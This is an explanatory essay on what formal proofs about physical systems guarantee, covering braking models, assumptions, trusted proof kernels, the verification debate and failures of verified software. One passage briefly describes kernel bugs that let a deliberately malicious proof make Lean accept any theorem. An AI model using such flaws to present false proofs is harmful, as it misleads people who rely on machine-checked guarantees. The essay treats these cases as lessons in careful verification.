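# What a Formal Guarantee About a Physical System Proves, and What It Takes to Check It

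## Models, specifications and proofs

A formal guarantee about a machine is a proof that a mathematical description of the machine always behaves in a required way. Computer scientists developed such proofs for programs and later extended them to machines that move under computer control, called cyber-physical systems. Researchers have used one program, KeYmaera X, to verify designs including ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X (Platzer, 2019, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*).

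A train can approach a signal at any speed and from any distance, so no railway can test every combination on the track. A proof can cover all of them at once, but only for a mathematical model of the train. How far the result applies to a real train depends on how well the model's equations match its behavior.

In the train example, the *system* is the physical train, its brakes, its onboard computer and the track it runs on. A *model* is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, usually far simpler than either. (AI language models are a different thing.) A model of a moving machine typically combines differential equations, which give the rates at which position and speed change, with program steps in which a controller sets a new acceleration. Researchers call this combination a hybrid system. A *specification* is a precise statement of the behaviour that engineers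 require or forbid, for instance that the train never passes a certain point. A *proof* is a chain of logical steps showing that the model meets the specification, and the theorem it establishes is a *model guarantee*. A *system claim* is a statement about the physical system, such as that the real train stops in time, which is what passengers care about. Supporting that claim takes both the model guarantee and *assumptions* that hold on the actual railway.

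John Regehr, a computer scientist who tests compilers, distinguishes in his essay *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* between the property people have in mind and the formula they write down for it. His example is a program that sorts a list. The obvious specification is that the output must be in order, but this omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that ignores its input and always returns 1, 2, 3 meets that specification, and someone could correctly prove that it does.

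### A train that has to stop

In the most advanced form of the European Train Control System, a signalling standard, a control centre radios each train permission to run as far as a certain point. In *European Train Control System* (2009), Platzer and Quesel worked out the conditions under which a train can always stay within that limit. The core of their result requires only school calculus.

Let x be the train's position along the track, v its speed, and m the point it must not pass. With the brakes fully on, the train loses speed at a constant rate b, which is greater than zero. The model is

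x' = v, v' = −b, for as long as v ≥ 0.

The prime mark means "rate of change over time", so position changes at the rate v and speed falls at the rate b. The condition v ≥ 0 is necessary because brakes don't make a train reverse, but the second equation alone would eventually make the speed negative. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) adds the same condition to its model of a car for the same reason.

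The specification is x ≤ m at every moment. The theorem is that the braking train meets it whenever

v² ≤ 2b(m − x)

holds at the moment the brakes take effect. To prove this, compare how fast the two sides change. The rate of change of v² is 2v times v', which is −2bv. On the right-hand side b and m are constants and only x moves, so the rate of change is −2b times x', which is also −2bv. Both sides fall at the same rate, so the gap between them never changes. If the right-hand side was at least as large as the left at the start, it remains so until the train stands still. A square is never negative, so 2b(m − x) is never negative either, and since b is positive, x never exceeds m.

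An inequality that stays true while the model runs is an *invariant*. The argument did not need a formula for the train's position at a given time. This matters little here, because such a formula is easy to find, but it matters a great deal for equations that nobody can solve.

At v = 40 m/s (144 km/h) and b = 1 m/s², the inequality becomes 1,600 ≤ 2(m − x), so the train needs at least 800 metres to stop. If it starts braking exactly 800 metres before m, it stops there after 40 seconds. If it starts at 790 metres, it is still moving at about 4.5 m/s when it reaches m. Platzer and Quesel proved that, in their model, a braking train respects its limit if and only if the inequality holds at the start. Their version also allows a permitted speed d at m, in which case v² − d² replaces v².

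All this concerns a train that is already braking. A real controller reads its sensors at intervals and may be accelerating in between. Suppose it can accelerate at a rate of up to A for up to ε seconds before it next reacts. Platzer and Quesel showed that braking must then begin at a distance of at least

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

With A = 0.5 m/s² and a one-second delay, the train at 40 m/s needs about 60 metres more, or 860 in all. They found no such conditions in the signalling system's official specification, although safety depends on them. The first model they built from that specification allowed collisions.

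### What the proof covers

A test runs the real train on a real track and settles one case, with one speed and one distance. The braking theorem covers every starting speed, every distance and every value of b, because all three are variables in the theorem.

Simulation is easier to confuse with proof, since both work on the model and run on a computer. But a simulation calculates what the model does from particular starting values. Rushby (2007) explains in *What Use is Verified Software?* that formal methods can establish properties of all reachable states, meaning every condition the model can get into, while simulation can only sample them. Even after ten thousand simulated stops without an overrun, the next one could overrun.

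Tests use a real train, while the proof uses a model of one. The model represents the combined effect of rails, weather and brake wear on the train's stopping power by a single number, b, which stays constant throughout the stop. If a train with worn brakes overruns the signal, the theorem is still true, but its assumptions don't hold for that train. A better model can include some of these effects, and Platzer and Quesel go on to allow for wind and friction as a bounded error in the acceleration. But as Mitsch points out in *Formal Artifacts as Explanations for System Correctness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, some gap between model and system remains however detailed the model becomes.

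*Verification* is showing that a model or program meets its specification. *Validation* is gathering evidence that the model and the specification fit the real system and its intended use. Platzer describes verification as building the model right and validation as building the right model. In his example, a file containing a verified model of a bouncing ball is renamed as a car. The proof still goes through, but it doesn't make any car safer. The model isn't even right for balls, because the proof assumes that the ball rebounds without losing any speed.

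A poor model can also make a theorem true for a reason that has nothing to do with the design. Quesel and colleagues describe a cruise control that must keep a car at or below a set speed. In their first model, the equations of motion apply only while the speed is within the limit. The proof succeeds, but it also succeeds for a faulty controller that only accelerates, because the car can never exceed the limit in this model. Once they let the motion continue on both sides of the limit, the proof succeeds for the sound controller and fails for the faulty one. Writing x ≤ m into the train model next to v ≥ 0 would "prove" the train safe by the same mistake, even though each step of the proof would be correct.

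### Theorem proving and model checking

A theorem prover is a program that builds a proof by deduction, breaking a large statement into smaller ones until each is simple enough to settle. KeYmaera X starts from a single formula that combines the initial conditions, the model and the specification. If the controller may either accelerate or brake, the prover splits the formula in two and needs a proof for each option. If the controller repeats its work indefinitely, the proof needs an invariant, and it must show that the invariant holds at the start, that one round of control and motion preserves it, and that it implies the specification. The prover can handle the motion by comparing rates of change, as in the braking proof. That leaves ordinary algebra over the real numbers, which standard procedures can decide, though slowly when there are many variables. Finding the invariant is often the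 hard part. Software discovers some invariants, and people who know the design supply others. Platzer and Quesel used the braking inequality as the invariant for the full train controller.

A model checker searches the states that a model can reach. It starts with all the permitted starting states, computes which states can follow, and repeats this until it reaches a forbidden state or finds nothing new. If the model has finitely many states, as a simple arrangement of signals and switches does, the search can in principle visit every one. Position and speed vary continuously, so tools for hybrid systems work with sets of states, such as every speed between 39 and 40 m/s over a ten-metre stretch of track. A model checker needs less human guidance than a theorem prover, and when the design is faulty it can produce a concrete run that ends in the violation. Platzer and Quesel described a drawback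 in 2009, which was that such tools needed specific numbers for most quantities. The tools could examine a train with b = 1 but could not derive the condition for every b, and a numerical counterexample did not reveal which general condition was missing.

### Why a small checker deserves more trust

Provers are also large programs, and *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2020) describes how they can go wrong. The original KeYmaera, the forerunner of KeYmaera X, had a convenient mechanism that applied each rule of deduction in more general settings than the programmer had written it for. This is harmless for most rules, but with the rule about repeated actions, the prover could wrongly assume that facts about the start of the journey held in every later round. If it went on assuming a speed of 40 m/s after the train had begun to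 brake, it could "prove" false statements.

The remedy is to separate finding a proof from checking it. Finding a proof may take guesswork and long searches, but a short program, called the *proof checker* or kernel, can confirm that each step follows from a fixed list of rules. In *KeYmaera X*, Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues kept all the search outside a kernel of about 1,700 lines and let only the kernel issue a certificate for a theorem. A bug in the search may then waste time or miss a proof, but it can't produce a false theorem. In the slides that accompanied the paper in 2015, Fulton and colleagues compared how many lines of code users of various tools had to trust: 65,989 for the old KeYmaera, 100,000 for SpaceEx, a tool that searches through sets of states, and 396 for HOL Light, a prover for general mathematics. They advised readers to treat these figures with caution because the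 tools differ in language and in what they can do. Even so, an expert can read 1,700 lines closely, which hardly anyone could do with 66,000.

A short checker is also easier to reimplement. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, separates search from the kernel in the same way, and several programmers have independently written kernels for it. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, according to a 2026 presentation on Lean.

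A false proof can still get past a second kernel, though. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, with help from the AI system GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that let a malicious program make Lean's official kernel accept any theorem, and the developers fixed it in the release of 22 July. Six days later another release fixed a different bug with the same effect, which Ramana Kumar had found. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this second bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* attributes the official kernel's fault to a programming mistake and finds no flaw in Lean's underlying logic. Both attacks required deliberate trickery, so they cast little doubt on proofs that people wrote in good faith, but they matter more where the author of a proof has a reason to cheat.

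Besides its kernel, KeYmaera X relies on outside programs such as Mathematica for its algebra, and users must trust their answers unless someone checks them separately. The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. It includes the definitions, the specification and the assumptions as well as the checker. According to Lean's documentation, checking a finished proof again with Lean's re-checking tool is meaningful if one believes the formal statement of the theorem. For the train, that statement includes x' = v, v' = −b and x ≤ m. A checker can confirm the algebra that connects them without any information about what a particular train's brakes can do.

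## How a theorem becomes a claim about a real system

The braking theorem is about three quantities in a pair of equations. Drawing a conclusion about the railway's train from it takes a separate inference, which engineers make whenever they rely on a formal guarantee, whether or not they write it down. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) state this inference in general form and review a decade of research papers to see how much of it other researchers had spelled out.

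### The inference step by step

Their version has four ingredients. W is the real system, and E is the set of conditions it meets in operation, such as weather, gradients and the behaviour of other people. M is the model. D is the material that engineers prepared beforehand, for instance brake-test records or the data that trained a learned component. The inference then runs:

- M, together with D, meets the specification (the model guarantee).
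- The assumptions hold for W, E, M and D taken together.
- Therefore W, operating in E, behaves as required (the system claim).

The model guarantee does not involve W or E, and the system claim does not involve M or D. Only the assumptions involve all four.

For the train, M is the pair of equations with b = 1 m/s², and D is the record of the brake tests that gave that figure. One assumption is that this train, on this line and in today's weather, loses speed at the rate in the model. Rain can make that assumption false without affecting the proof. Li and colleagues give an example from machine learning, in which engineers calibrate a monitor on recorded data. The monitor's stated reliability holds in operation only if the new observations follow the same statistical distribution as the recordings.

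The list of assumptions must also be complete for the conclusion to follow. If an engineer lists the braking rate and the position measurement but forgets that brakes take time to act, every assumption on the list can be true and the train can still overrun.

Assuming the conclusion would complete any list of assumptions. "The train stops before m" could be true or false of a real train, so it qualifies as an assumption under the definition, but adding it makes the inference valid and pointless. An assumption is useful when it is easier to check than the system claim. Engineers can't observe every future approach to every signal, but they can measure a braking rate on a test track.

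### Why the proof stops at the model

*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper about proofs of software security, contrasts deductive statements, which follow from axioms, with inductive ones, which people infer from observations. A proof is deductive and a claim about a deployed system is inductive, so the proof alone can't establish the claim. An observation can't refute a sound proof either, so worn brakes don't refute the braking theorem. When attackers found how to change a computer's memory cells without writing to them, the proofs that had assumed this was impossible remained valid for their models.

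Even when a model is detailed, engineers can't judge whether it is accurate enough until they know which property they want to prove with it. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a proof, by Khakpour and colleagues, that one program running on an ARM processor can't leak information to another. The model describes the effect of each processor instruction and is about 7,000 lines long. For some instructions, ARM's manual deliberately leaves the result unspecified and allows it to vary from one moment to the next, but the model represents every such result by one fixed, unknown constant. Murray and van Oorschot think this does little harm to the proof about leaks because, under the manual's rules, these results must not reveal protected information. But someone could also use the model to prove that a certain instruction always returns the same unknown value, which is false of real processors.

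The train model has the same feature. If the real brakes are stronger than b = 1, the model is wrong, but the train still stops before m. A proof that the train stops level with the platform couldn't use this model, because the real train would stop too early.

### Facts about the world and instructions to the programmer

Thirty years earlier, in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995), Jackson and Zave worked out a similar inference for people who write control software. Their example is a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A visitor inserts a coin and pushes the barrier to an intermediate position, from which it rotates by itself and lets the visitor in. A computer can lock and unlock the barrier. The zoo wants the number of entries never to exceed the number of coins, and it doesn't want the computer to keep out anyone who has paid.

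The computer can't bring this about directly. It receives signals for coins and pushes but not for entries, and it can't make anybody pay. It can only lock the barrier in time. Locking keeps out visitors who haven't paid only because pushes and entries always alternate and nobody can push a locked barrier. Hydraulic damping ensures that at least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry, and at least 10 more before the next push. The computer therefore has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier after the push that uses up the last coin. Jackson and Zave suggest that it wait for part of that time, because another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary.

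They call what the zoo wants the *requirement*. By "specification" they mean something narrower than usual, namely how the computer must behave at its connections to the outside world. The facts about turnstile and visitors are the properties of the environment, or *domain knowledge*. Developers have done their job when

domain knowledge, specification of the computer ⊢ requirement,

where the sign ⊢ means that the statement on the right follows logically from those on the left. If the damping wears out and visitors can push the barrier every half second, the computer can lock within 760 milliseconds, exactly as specified, and someone still gets in without paying.

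Jackson and Zave insist on keeping facts and wishes in separate documents, because the two can look alike once they are written as formulas. "The train loses 1 m/s of speed every second" is a fact about the brakes, if it is true, and somebody has to measure it. If it is false, a programmer can't correct it by more carefully implementing a wish such as "The computer applies the brakes 800 metres before m."

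They also ask developers to say in plain words what each symbol stands for before using it in a formula. In the train model, x should be the position of the front of the train. If the onboard computer reports the position of an antenna 20 metres further back, the theorem guarantees only that the antenna stops before m.

Finally, they explicitly treat the electrical signals between the turnstile and the computer as instantaneous, which they consider reasonable for a turnstile. If the delay mattered, they would model the wire as a separate part of the environment.

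### The assumptions behind the braking theorem

On a fast train the delay does matter. Suppose the brakes take full effect one second after the computer calls for them and the train keeps its speed in the meantime. At 40 m/s it covers 40 metres before it begins to slow down, so it needs

40 × 1 + 40² / (2 × 1) = 840 metres

instead of 800. This is Platzer and Quesel's formula for the full controller with the acceleration A set to zero. Their train could also speed up during the delay, which is why it needed 60 extra metres.

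Delay matters proportionally more for slow machines, because the distance covered during the delay grows with speed, while the braking distance grows with the square of speed. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that moves at 1.2 m/s and reacts after a quarter of a second. The robot needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a 0.2-metre margin, and covers nearly a third of that distance before it starts to brake.

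Besides instant braking, the theorem assumes that the brakes deliver a constant deceleration b and that the computer has the train's exact position and speed. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails and the others hold. In each case the computer's figures are a speed of 40 m/s, b = 1 m/s² and 800 metres to go, and it applies the brakes at once.

| Assumption | What is true on the track | Speed at m | Distance past m |
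|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rate is 1 m/s² | It is 0.9 m/s² | 12.6 m/s | 89 m |
| Position is exact | The train is 10 m further on | 4.5 m/s | 10 m |
| Speed is exact | The train is moving at 41 m/s | 9.0 m/s | 41 m |
| Brakes act instantly | They act after one second | 8.9 m/s | 40 m |

If all four fail at once, the train overshoots by 185 metres. This is slightly more than the sum of the four separate distances, because extra speed adds more stopping distance when the brakes are weak.

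The theorem is still useful, because its assumptions are stricter than the proof requires. For example, it assumes that the train brakes at a constant rate b. If the real rate varies during the stop but never drops below b, then v² falls at a rate of at least 2bv, while 2b(m − x) still falls at exactly 2bv. So if v² is no larger than 2b(m − x) at the start, it stays no larger, and the train still stops in time. The proof therefore only requires a braking rate of at least b, which a real train can satisfy.

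The other assumptions allow the same treatment. If engineers can vouch for a position error of at most 10 metres, a speed error of at most 1 m/s, a delay of at most one second and a braking rate of at least 0.9 m/s², the computer should brake when its figures show 40 m/s and

10 + 41 × 1 + 41² / (2 × 0.9) ≈ 985 metres

to go. The price is that a train whose brakes and instruments all perform perfectly will stop 185 metres earlier than it had to. On a busy line that costs capacity, so a railway has a reason to measure these limits accurately and not simply to choose generous ones.

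### Assumptions that cannot all be true

Adding assumptions makes a theorem easier to prove, but a careless addition can contradict the other assumptions and make the theorem trivially true. The statement "if the assumptions hold, the train stops before m" is false only if there is a case in which the assumptions hold and the train doesn't stop before m. Contradictory assumptions never hold together, so there can be no counterexample and the statement is true. It would still be true if "the train stops before m" were replaced with any other conclusion. Logicians call such a statement *vacuously* true, and a guarantee of this kind is a vacuous guarantee.

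Suppose one team assumes b ≥ 1 because every train in the fleet brakes at least that well on dry rails, while another assumes b ≤ 0.8 with wet leaves in mind. Neither team states the rail conditions. Together, the two assumptions imply that 1 ≤ 0.8, and hence that 0.2 ≤ 0. Multiplying both sides by any positive number shows that every positive number is at most zero. If x − m were positive, it would also be at most zero, so x ≤ m and the train never passes its limit. The same argument applied to m − x proves that the train is never short of its limit. A proof checker will accept both theorems because every step is correct.

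Li and colleagues guard against this by requiring each assumption to be satisfiable, meaning that some combination of system, environment, model and data makes it true. They also require it to be falsifiable, and they left statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably" out of their survey because nobody could say what would count as a violation. In the example with the leaves, however, each team's assumption is satisfiable by itself, and the conflict appears only when the assumptions are combined. If a single case, such as v = 40, b = 1 and m − x = 800, meets every condition on the list, the conditions don't contradict each other.

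A mathematical example that satisfies a theorem's assumptions doesn't show that any real system does. The braking theorem in its simplest form assumes brakes that act instantly, which no real train has. Its assumptions are consistent, and many mathematical examples satisfy them, but read strictly, the theorem applies to no real train. The version that allows a delay of up to one second does apply to real trains, provided their brakes act within that time. To show that a guarantee has practical content, engineers need a real example, such as a train whose measured delay, braking rate and instrument errors all fall within the stated limits.

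### What researchers write down

Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Of these, 43 dealt with verification, 36 with control and 25 with runtime assurance, which means checking or correcting a system while it operates. They looked for assumptions introduced by phrases such as "given", "under" and "provided that", as well as by the word "assume". They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and classified the assumptions using 14 labels. An assumption could have several labels, so the percentages below are shares of the 637 labels assigned.

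Assumptions about the model made up 53.8% of the total. External constraints, such as other road users, faults and the reliability of outside tools like simulators, made up 19.0%. Physical matters, such as timing, actuator limits and starting conditions, made up 18.7%, and sensing and perception together made up the remaining 8.5%.

The figure for models combines two kinds of assumption. The most common label by far, at 35.5%, was for properties that the proofs needed from the chosen mathematics, such as a function being smooth enough for a certain method to work. That is more than twice the 14.3% for whether the model fits the real system. Li and colleagues warn that their label for mathematical properties may have become a catch-all, so the true ratio could be smaller.

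One of the four gaps the survey identifies is a shortage of stated assumptions about sensing and perception. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, and a machine is unlikely to be safe if it misses obstacles or misjudges its own position. Yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees. The survey cites a 2021 paper by Yang and Ozay, on controllers that sometimes fail to receive a measurement, as an example of better practice. They state in full that their safety guarantee holds only if no more than a fixed number of measurements go missing in any period of a given length.

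Li and colleagues report similar omissions elsewhere. Papers that use neural networks seldom state their assumptions about the network, and mostly treat it as one more mathematical function. When such a guarantee fails, it is hard to tell whether the network caused the failure. Many guarantees of safety and robustness, like the braking theorem, also hold only if the system starts within a certain range of states, and Li and colleagues ask authors to state this condition explicitly. Most papers express uncertainty as fixed limits, and comparatively few use probabilities.

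Nobody knows what share of assumptions should concern sensing, so the 8.5% figure alone doesn't show a gap. The case for one depends on the surveyors' judgement that particular guarantees rely on good measurements without mentioning them. They sorted the assumptions by hand, and a second person checked between 10 and 20% of the work. They also chose papers with explicit guarantees, which favours work on modelling, and they acknowledge that authors may omit assumptions for lack of space. A manufacturer could have precise sensor limits in its internal documents even if the published theorem lacks them. But someone who has only the paper can't apply the guarantee to a real system, because the paper's list of conditions to check is incomplete.

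They advise stating limits on noise, delay and missing data, and showing how the guarantee changes as those limits tighten or relax. The table for the train is a small example of this.

### The dispute about proofs and physical machines

Computer scientists have argued for decades over whether the step from model to machine undermines program proofs altogether. Program proofs began before this argument did; McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dates Alan Turing's proof of a small program to 1948.

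The best-known early attack on program verification came from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. Their main argument was that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read, use and repair the proof, and that nobody would do this for a 20,000-line proof about a billing program. They also raised the problem of transfer. Requirements are informal and programs are formal, so somebody must take an informal step from one to the other. They imagined a programmer whose computer prints "VERIFIED" for a program, but who still "does not know within what limits it will work", or what it does outside those limits. They added that engineers can't deduce by logic that bridges stand or that airplanes fly.

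From this, De Millo and colleagues concluded that nobody could verify a system large enough for real use, and that the message would never appear. That prediction was wrong, since by 2009 researchers had proved the correctness of seL4, an operating system core of about 7,500 lines of C. The remark about limits has held up better, since the seL4 proofs come with a careful list of assumptions. Leslie Lamport answered the article at the time, and in a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* he similarly credits De Millo and colleagues with excellent observations but wrong conclusions. He objects that they offered readers a choice between engineering without any verification and a naive faith in it, though he concedes that quite a few people did hold the naive view.

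Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) focuses on the relation between models and the world. Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, was addressing a conference on accidental nuclear war, and he opened with a warning system that had mistaken the rising moon for a missile attack. He argued that every model must leave things out to make calculation possible, but a machine acts on the world with everything in it. For example, some traffic lights detect cars by the metal in them, and bicycles contain too little metal to be detected. Someone could prove that the controller handles every vehicle in its model of traffic correctly, and a cyclist would still be left waiting at a red light. Smith argued that logicians have a precise theory of how programs relate to models, but "we have no theory" of how models relate to the world. He thought "verification" was the wrong word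 for what the proofs achieve.

Eleven years later, Peter Ladkin went through Smith's argument point by point in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996). He agrees that a proof of correctness doesn't guarantee that a program will do what people intend, and notes that almost everyone in the field agrees, including those who write the proofs. But he rejects the idea that a model always distorts. A scale model of an aircraft is a different object from the aircraft, but someone who counts five oranges in a bowl gets the number right even though the count leaves out their colour and taste. Similarly, a model can be exactly right about the number of carriages in a train even if its braking rate is an approximation. Ladkin's reply limits Smith's claim but doesn't refute it, because most of the assumptions that decide whether a train stops are approximations.

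Ladkin also shows how to deal with things that resist proof, such as a pilot's behaviour, by turning background assumptions about them into explicit conditions of the theorem. For example, the theorem can take the form "if the pilot follows the procedures, the aircraft stays within its limits". This is as rigorous as any other theorem, but it doesn't prove that pilots follow the procedures.

*Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1988) began the fiercest round of the debate. In it, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the notion of program verification rests on an ambiguity between an algorithm, which is a logical structure that people can prove things about, and a program running on a computer, which is a physical cause of physical effects. People have to learn from experience what a running program will do, he argued. He concluded that verification, as a completely reliable way of guaranteeing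 a program's performance, was "not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten researchers replied to Fetzer in a letter to *Communications of the ACM*, which had published his article. *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of attacking a straw man. The researchers wrote that no one in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware, and that many technical papers carefully stated the limits. They took him to be saying that verification is useless because it provides no certainty, and pointed out that the same reasoning would condemn most of theoretical computer science.

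Fetzer replied on the same pages that he had never called verification useless, but that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee what a machine will do. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but isn't conclusive. In a later online exchange, he repeated that program verification can exist as a branch of applied mathematics. On these terms, he and his critics largely agreed on the logic, but they still disagreed about whether anyone had made the exaggerated claim. Fetzer said that two eminent computer scientists, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, had made it, while the ten denied that the field aimed for such a guarantee.

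Exaggerated claims about what a proof guarantees are common outside the field. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot searched the web and found more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own website explains that its proofs guarantee no such thing. Murray and van Oorschot compare the assumptions of a proof to the fine print of an insurance policy, which the people most affected by it are the least likely to read.

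Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist and one of the ten signatories, later stated the limits as bluntly as Fetzer had. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She adds that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

Some replies to Fetzer prove less than they seem to. In a mailing-list message, *Fetzer* (2019), Ladkin offers a five-line refutation. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and any program, including one running on real hardware, meets a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", so real programs can be verified. This refutes the claim that verifying them is always impossible, but only by using a specification that every program meets, which doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a train will stop.

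The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson gives a stronger answer in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He observes that physicists have proved theorems about planets and black holes since Newton. These theorems are about mathematical models, and physicists use them to make predictions, which they then check. No model is guaranteed to still be right tomorrow, and Newton's laws fail for electrons, but they are accurate enough to land people on the moon. If the gap between model and world made proofs worthless, it would also make the calculations behind every bridge worthless. De Millo and colleagues had granted that people trust the equations for stress in structures because they see bridges that stand. Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary.

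Testing can't simply replace proof, because software that works well in most conditions can still fail in a very specific one. A driver who takes a car for a short run can predict fairly well how it will handle a steep hill, but Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A proof covers every case the model includes, so it would cover this one only if the model included leaves.

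Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, one of the researchers behind seL4, as saying that the proof takes the 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", so people who worry about attacks can concentrate on what remains. When Paulson asked Klein what his team still tests, the list included code that the proof assumes to be correct, configurations that the proof doesn't cover, speed and timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test code that they have proved correct, to find out whether the behaviour they specified is the behaviour they wanted.

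## What went wrong in systems that met their specifications

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and went over an earth bank. Fire destroyed the aircraft, an Airbus A320. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993* lists two deaths among the 70 people aboard. The software that released the spoilers and thrust reversers had followed its specification. Nobody had formally verified it, but the accident is a well-documented physical example of a false assumption. Researchers have since found similar failures around formally verified programs.

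### Lufthansa flight 2904

An A320 slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, spoilers and thrust reversers. Spoilers are wing panels that rise to reduce lift, putting the aircraft's weight on its wheels, and reversers turn the engines' airflow forwards. Both can be deadly in flight. In 1991, a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed over Thailand, and all 223 people aboard died. To prevent deployment in flight, the A320's computers kept the reversers and the full set of spoilers locked until the aircraft was on the ground.

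The computers could not detect that directly, so they relied on measurements of the load on the two main landing gear legs and the speed of the wheels. They released the spoilers if both legs carried at least 6.3 tonnes or if the wheels were turning at 72 knots (133 km/h) or more. They released the reversers based on the load alone.

A crew that had just landed reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, on the approach, so the pilot of flight 2904 followed the flight manual and came in faster than usual. The *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* describe a very light touchdown, in which the left landing gear leg didn't compress far enough for the computer to treat it as a landing. The computer couldn't promptly detect the landing from the wheel speeds either, because the tyres slid on a film of water and the wheels were slow to spin up. The spoilers and reversers activated about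 nine seconds late. In that time the aircraft covered roughly 750 of the runway's 2,800 metres.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, Airbus had one requirement that the devices stay locked in the air and another that they work on the runway. Each depends on its own piece of domain knowledge:

- Locked in the air: if both legs carry the load or the wheels are turning fast, the aircraft is on the runway.
- Working on the runway: if the aircraft is on the runway, both legs carry the load or the wheels are turning fast.

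At Warsaw the aircraft was on the runway for nine seconds while neither sign of landing was present. This violated the assumption that an aircraft on the runway always shows at least one of them, which a proof that the reversers work on the runway would have needed. It was still true that an aircraft in the air shows neither sign, so a proof that the reversers stay locked in flight would have succeeded and been right about the real aircraft. A proof that the software followed its rule would also have succeeded. A lower load threshold would have released the spoilers and reversers sooner, but it would have increased the risk that they deploy before touchdown.

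The false assumption was only part of the cause. In its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the Polish investigating commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions after the windshear warning. It listed the design of the braking systems and the manual's lack of information about longer landing distances as contributing factors. People argued a good deal about the software in online discussions of the crash. The engineer Clive Leyman objected that these arguments were mostly qualitative, and that nobody could judge whether an effect was important without numbers. He took the figures for his *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) from the official report.

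### Verified programs and the code around them

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for faults in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, all of which had machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that hold copies of the same data and have to keep them consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes.

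Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the operating system. Chapar, for instance, could return inconsistent data if the network delivered the same packet twice, as networks occasionally do, because the shim layer didn't filter out duplicates as the proof required. In Verdi, a crash while the program was saving its state could lose data. Three bugs were in specifications, including one that was too weak to prevent a request from being carried out twice. The other two were in the tools around the prover, and one of these bugs could make a tool report success when the prover had crashed.

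CompCert is a verified compiler that translates C programs into machine code. Its proof shows that the machine code behaves as the C program requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers by generating random C programs, compiling each one with several compilers and comparing the results. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in widely used compilers. They also found bugs in CompCert, including some in its front end, the part that reads the C program. The proof didn't cover the front end at the time.

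The testers also found a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. An instruction that reserves memory has a 16-bit field for the amount, which can't hold a number beyond 32,768. The model omitted this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction with 44,432 in that field. Its developers had relied on the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject numbers that don't fit, and in this case it did. About six years of processor time spent on testing turned up no wrong code from CompCert's verified optimisation passes, whereas many of the errors in other compilers came from their optimisation passes.

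A case from 2026 has the same pattern. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems is that any data smaller than one gigabyte comes back unchanged after compression and decompression. A program that copied its input without compressing it would also satisfy that theorem. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had a Claude agent attack lean-zip for a weekend, after removing the theorems so that the agent wouldn't give up early. The agent mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered or random inputs to try to make it crash.

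After about 105.8 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which no theorem covered, relied on the file size stated in the archive. A 156-byte archive could state a file size of several exabytes, causing the program to run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. But 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum came out as 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and let the program read far more data into them, overwriting the memory that followed. Anyone who relies on a proof about a compiled Lean program assumes that the runtime works, so this bug affected programs that have nothing to do with compression.

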